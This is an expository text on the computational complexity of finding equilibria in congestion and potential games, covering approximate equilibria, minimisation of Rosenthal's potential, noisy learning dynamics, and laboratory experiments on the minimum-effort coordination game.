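The algorithm finds this outcome without simulating any moves. It replaces each link with three parallel copies that can carry one player each. The copies have the link's prices for one, two and three users, so the link from S to X becomes three links with prices 2, 3 and 5. The algorithm then finds the cheapest way to send three players from S to T. The cheapest solution fills the cheaper copies first, so two players on the link from S to X add 2 + 3 to the total, as in Rosenthal's potential. The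 solution therefore minimises the potential over all outcomes. Finding it is a minimum-cost flow problem, for which fast methods are well known.

Ackermann and colleagues extended the method to players who share only an origin or only a destination. If players differ in both, the copies have to carry several kinds of traffic at once, and the standard flow methods no longer apply.

### Looser and stricter kinds of equilibrium

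An equilibrium in which players may randomise is an easier target, since every pure equilibrium also counts as one. But Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* that finding one is as hard as any problem in the class CLS, even in networks where every price is proportional to the number of users. CLS consists of the problems in both PLS and PPAD, and PPAD contains the problem of finding the equilibria in Nash's theorem.

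Stricter kinds of equilibrium are no easier to find. A perfect equilibrium remains reasonable if every player has a tiny chance of choosing any strategy by mistake. In *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*, Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026) proved that finding a pure perfect equilibrium is PLS-complete in general, but that a fast algorithm exists for networks with a common origin and destination. Allowing for mistakes can also greatly speed up or slow down best replies. In some games players reach an ordinary equilibrium quickly but need exponentially many moves to reach a perfect one, and in others the reverse is true.

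### Ignoring small savings does not always help

Since players may spend most of their moves on tiny savings, one could look instead for a ρ-approximate equilibrium, where no player can cut their cost by more than a factor ρ. But Skopalik and Vöcking (2008) proved in *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* that finding one is PLS-complete for every ρ that a computer can calculate quickly, however large. Scheder and Tantow (2025) give a much shorter proof in *Lexicographic PLS-complete problems*.

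The game for exact equilibria is not enough for this, because a player there might reduce the weight of their violated clauses from 5 to 4, an improving move that cuts their cost by a factor of only 1.25. Scheder and Tantow avoid such moves by ranking the clauses so that each one matters more than all lower-ranked clauses together.

Their clauses have up to four variables, and a clause is satisfied if at least one variable has the value the clause specifies for it. The variables are again players who choose true or false. Each clause is a facility, and a player in the clause uses it if their value differs from the specified one. If all the players in clause number j use it, the clause is violated and its cost is (1 + ρ)ʲ. Otherwise its cost is 0.

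When ρ = 2, the prices of clauses 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 3, 9 and 27. Suppose a player's switch satisfies clause 3 and leaves the status of every higher-ranked clause unchanged. Before the switch, the player paid at least 27. The higher-ranked clauses that are still violated don't contain this player, because the switch would have satisfied them. The player therefore now pays at most 1 + 3 + 9 = 13, which is less than half of 27. By the same calculation for any ρ, every switch that improves the ranking cuts the player's cost by more than a factor ρ, so a ρ-approximate equilibrium is a solution of the clause problem.

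The main step is Scheder and Tantow's proof that this ranked version of the clause problem is still PLS-complete, which encodes a computer circuit in the clauses. The hardness result for the game holds even when every player has only two strategies and at most four players can use any facility. It also holds for exponential prices, and for polynomial prices if their degree may grow with the number of clauses. With 100 clauses and ρ = 2, the proof uses the 550th power of the load.

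### When large savings are enough

The number of moves is small if no player's cost is tiny compared with the potential. Suppose each player always pays at least 1 and switches only when that cuts their cost by at least 10%. Each move then lowers the potential by at least 0.1, so if the potential starts at 10,000, the players make at most 100,000 moves.

*Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues, 2011) describes a theorem of Chien and Sinclair that needs no such lower limit on costs. The theorem requires that all players choose from the same strategies and that one extra user raise a facility's cost by at most a fixed factor β. This rules out sudden jumps, such as a cost that is zero for three users and high for four. For polynomial costs of degree d with nonnegative coefficients, β is at most 2ᵈ.

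This is because players with the same available strategies can copy each other. Suppose that players move only when doing so cuts their cost by at least a fraction ε, where ε is at most one half, and that the player who can save the most always moves next. Let H be the highest cost among the players. Total cost is at least the potential when prices never fall with use, so H is at least the potential divided by the number of players n.

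The mover was paying at least H/(2β), so the move saves at least εH/(2β). If the mover had been paying less than H/(2β), the player who pays H could have copied the mover's new strategy, met at most one more user at each facility, and paid less than H/2. That player would have saved more than the mover's entire cost, so the mover would not have been the player with the most to save.

Each move therefore lowers the potential by at least a fraction ε/(2βn) of its value. With 100 players, prices equal to the number of users (β = 2) and ε = 0.1, this fraction is 1/4,000, so at most about 27,600 moves can occur before the potential falls to a thousandth of its starting value.

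Players cannot copy each other if they have different strategies available. Skopalik and Vöcking constructed such games, with prices that cannot jump, in which every sequence of moves with large savings from a certain outcome to an approximate equilibrium is exponentially long.

### Choosing who moves next

Caragiannis and colleagues avoid this problem when prices are polynomials of fixed degree. Their algorithm starts from a particular outcome and chooses the order of the moves so that the players need only a polynomial number of best replies.

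The algorithm starts each player at the strategy that would have the lowest cost if nobody else were present. It sorts the players into blocks by this cost, with very large gaps between the limits of successive blocks, and processes the blocks from highest cost to lowest. In each phase, players in the current block move only if doing so greatly reduces their cost, while players in the next block move for almost any reduction. When no player in either block has such a move left, the algorithm permanently fixes the current block's strategies and begins the next phase.

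The gaps and the two thresholds keep later moves from giving players who have already stopped much reason to move again. By the time a block's phase starts, its players have almost reached an exact equilibrium among themselves. For linear prices, the potential of such an outcome is at most about twice the lowest possible value. If the players then move only when this cuts their cost by a factor slightly above 2, little potential remains for further moves, so these moves hardly affect earlier blocks. The result is a ρ-approximate equilibrium with ρ just above 2.

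Caragiannis, Fanelli, Gravin and Skopalik also extended the algorithm to players of different sizes. For prices that are not linear, they replaced the prices with similar ones that give the game an exact potential, so a player's move could raise that player's cost under the original prices. *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games via Best-Responses* (Giannakopoulos, Noarov and Schulz, 2018) instead uses an approximate potential for the original game. All the moves in its algorithm are best replies under the original prices, and its guarantee is better.

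| Players | Degree of the prices | Factor that a fast algorithm guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes | 1 | just above 2 |
| Equal sizes | d | d to the power of a multiple of d |
| Different sizes | 1 | just above 2.62 |
| Different sizes | d | roughly d²ᵈ, later improved to roughly dᵈ |

These factors are much larger than those at which an equilibrium is guaranteed to exist, which are 1 for equal sizes and d for different sizes. The algorithms also need nonnegative coefficients. If linear prices can have a negative constant, as in 3x − 2, finding a ρ-approximate equilibrium is again PLS-complete for every ρ.

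*ρ/(1-ε)-approximate pure Nash equilibria algorithms for weighted congestion games and their runtimes* (Ren, Wu and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to the existence guarantee by also limiting the players' sizes and the price coefficients. Players then need no elaborate order of moves. If the largest player is at most twice the size of the smallest and the prices have degree 10, players can reach an approximate equilibrium by moving only when this cuts their cost by a factor slightly above 2.9.

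The proven bound on the number of moves is polynomial but can be very large. It grows as the eleventh power of the number of players in this example, and in proportion to the largest ratio between two price coefficients.

### Finding the lowest potential

Improving moves can stop at any local minimum of the potential, but the outcome with the lowest potential is often a better equilibrium because its total cost tends to be low. *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues, 2025) determines when a fast algorithm can find this outcome. If a facility's price never falls as more players use it, the answer depends on how many facilities a player can use at once.

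| Facilities per player | All players have the same strategies | Strategies differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fast algorithm | fast algorithm |
| At most 2 | fast algorithm | NP-hard |
| 3 or more | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The table covers arbitrary sets of facilities. When all players in a network share an origin and a destination, the flow algorithm still works even if a route contains many links, because the routes have a special structure.

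In the hard cases, a fast algorithm can still find an outcome whose potential is at most 1.5, 2.84, 6.75 and 19.54 times the minimum for polynomial prices of degree 1, 2, 3 and 4, respectively. No fast algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor unless P = NP.

Minimising the potential is harder when prices fall with use. Suppose each facility costs 1 for a single user and nothing for two or more, and each player chooses one facility from a personal list. The potential then counts the facilities in use, so minimising it means serving everyone with as few facilities as possible, which is the set cover problem. Bilò and colleagues prove that in games with one facility per player and falling prices, no fast algorithm can guarantee a potential below H(n) times the minimum unless P = NP, and they give an algorithm that achieves this factor.

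The 2024 version of the paper leaves open whether a fast algorithm can find even one equilibrium when prices never fall, players have different strategies available, and each player uses at most two facilities.

### The minimum-effort game

Even when players reach an equilibrium quickly, the potential may have many local minima. In the minimum-effort game, n people work on a joint project whose success depends on whoever contributes least. Each chooses an effort and receives the group's lowest effort as a benefit, minus c per unit of their own effort, where c is between 0 and 1. Written as a cost, player i pays

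c · eᵢ − min(e₁, …, eₙ).

Every common effort level is an equilibrium, because a player who works one unit more than the others loses c and gains nothing, and a player who works one unit less saves c but loses 1 when the minimum falls. Everyone prefers the equilibrium with the highest effort.

The game has the exact potential

Φ = c · (e₁ + … + eₙ) − min(e₁, …, eₙ).

When one player changes effort, only that player's effort cost and the shared minimum change, and both appear in Φ as they do in the player's cost. If all players choose effort e, the potential is (nc − 1) · e, which is lowest at the lowest effort if nc is above 1 and at the highest effort if nc is below 1. With two players and c = 1/4, nc is 0.5, so the highest effort has the lowest potential. Adding six players or raising c to 3/4 would give the lowest effort the lowest potential instead.

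Selfish moves alone do not lead to the lowest potential. Suppose three players start with efforts of 3, 5 and 7. Each player's best reply is the lowest effort among the other two. If the first player moves first, they raise their effort to 5, and the third then lowers theirs to 5. If the other two move first, they both lower their effort to 3. The final effort depends on who moves first, but not on c, as long as c is between 0 and 1.

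### Why noisy play favours the lowest potential

Lawrence Blume showed in 1993 how small errors can favor the equilibrium with the lowest potential. At each step, one randomly chosen player reconsiders and picks each strategy with probability proportional to e^(−cost/μ), where μ measures the noise. The player usually picks the lowest-cost strategy but sometimes a worse one. If μ is close to zero, high-cost mistakes are extremely rare.

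In a game with an exact potential, the long-run share of time the players then spend at each outcome is proportional to e^(−Φ/μ). To see why, compare two outcomes s and s′ that differ only in player i's strategy. Moving from s to s′ is e^(−[cᵢ(s′) − cᵢ(s)]/μ) times as likely as moving back. Since the change in cost equals the change in Φ, this is also the ratio of the proposed time share at s′ to that at s. Play therefore moves from s to s′ as often as it moves back, and the shares stay constant. As the noise shrinks, nearly all the time goes to the outcomes with the lowest potential.

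In the two-player minimum-effort game with efforts of 1 or 2 and c = 1/4, the potential is −0.5 if both players choose 1, −1 if both choose 2, and −0.25 if they differ. With μ = 0.1, both choose 2 about 99% of the time. With c = 3/4 and the same μ, both choose 1 about 99% of the time.

Group size matters because raising everyone's effort takes more mistakes than lowering it. With n players at effort 1, n − 1 of them must raise their effort by mistake, each losing c, before the last player gains by following. With everyone at effort 2, one player's mistake, which loses that player 1 − c, is enough to make the others gain by reducing their effort. The two barriers, (n − 1) · c and 1 − c, are equal exactly when nc = 1.

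However, the long run can take a very long time to arrive. For 15 players with c = 1/2, the barrier is 7, and with μ = 0.1 the chance of enough mistakes to cross it is around e⁻⁷⁰. If the potential favours an equilibrium behind a barrier of this size, no real group would reach it by chance.

Blume's result also requires that players reconsider one at a time. *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (2026) cites Palaiopanos and colleagues' result that simultaneous learning can cycle or become chaotic even in a two-player congestion game.

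Ui's *Robust Equilibria of Potential Games* gives another reason to expect the outcome with the lowest potential, one that doesn't rely on players making mistakes. Suppose the players are slightly unsure which game they are playing, but the costs are almost always as described. In nearly all games with an exact potential, every such uncertain version has an equilibrium in which the players behave almost as they do in the outcome that minimises the potential. Other equilibria can disappear under a little uncertainty.

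### Laboratory groups of 14 to 16 people

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports experiments in which people played the minimum-effort game repeatedly. In each round, participants chose a whole number from 1 to 7 and then learned their group's minimum. *An experimental study of costly coordination* (Goeree and Holt, 2005) compares the results with the threshold nc = 1.

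With 14 to 16 players and an effort cost of 1/2, nc was about 7. By the last round, more than three-quarters of the participants chose the lowest effort, although everyone would have earned more if all had chosen the highest, 7. When effort was free, 96% chose the highest effort by the end. In pairs with an effort cost of 1/2, nc was exactly 1, so the potential is the same at every common effort level, and choices varied widely when partners changed at random.

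Monderer and Shapley noticed in 1996 that the large groups reached the equilibria with the lowest potential. But this is a weak test, because both values of nc are far from 1. When effort is free, 7 is also a safe choice whatever the others do, so almost any theory predicts it.

Uncertainty about the others could also explain the collapse to 1. If each person has a 10% chance of choosing 1, the minimum is 1 in 79% of groups of 15 but only 19% of pairs. When the minimum is 1, the rest can only adjust downwards. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, proposed an explanation of this kind, in which people adapt to what they observe.

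### Tests on both sides of the threshold

Goeree and Holt therefore varied the effort cost and kept the group size at two. In each of six sessions, ten students played ten rounds, with a new random partner every round. They could choose any effort from 110 to 170 and received the smaller of the two efforts in cents, minus the cost of their own effort. The cost was 1/4 per unit in three sessions and 3/4 in the other three, so nc was 0.5 or 1.5.

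Theories in which people only make best replies to past choices predict the same effort at both costs. Goeree and Holt found no significant difference in the first round, but by the fifth the low-cost and high-cost sessions clearly differed. In the last three rounds, average effort was 159 with the low cost and 126 with the high cost. Every low-cost session ended with higher effort than every high-cost session, which would happen by chance one time in twenty.

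The averages moved toward the lowest potential but stopped short of 170 and 110. Goeree and Holt attribute this to noise. They estimated μ from the sessions with pairs and used it to predict the results for groups of three. They also tested a version in which the benefit is the middle effort of the three instead of the lowest.

| Game | Effort cost | Predicted average effort | Observed in the last three rounds |
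|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, lowest effort counts | 1/4 | 154 | 159 |
| Pairs, lowest effort counts | 3/4 | 126 | 126 |
| Groups of three, lowest effort counts | 1/10 | 154 | 170 |
| Groups of three, lowest effort counts | 1/2 | 129 | close to 129 |
| Groups of three, middle effort counts | 0.1 | 150 | 157 |
| Groups of three, middle effort counts | 0.4 | 140 | 136 and 138 |
| Groups of three, middle effort counts | 0.6 | 130 | 113 |

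The predictions for groups of three are the stronger evidence because the estimate of μ did not use data from those groups, but four of the five predictions were tested in only one session each. They also fit an earlier finding by Knez and Camerer, who used an effort cost of 1/2 and saw coordination drop most between groups of two and three, where nc rises from 1 to 1.5.

The noisy theory does not account for the influence of a group's own history. In one high-cost session with pairs, early choices were unusually low and the average ended at 112, compared with 131 and 135 in the other two such sessions. In the group-of-three session with an effort cost of 1/10, all participants settled on 170 after the seventh round, whereas the theory predicts that random variation will continue.
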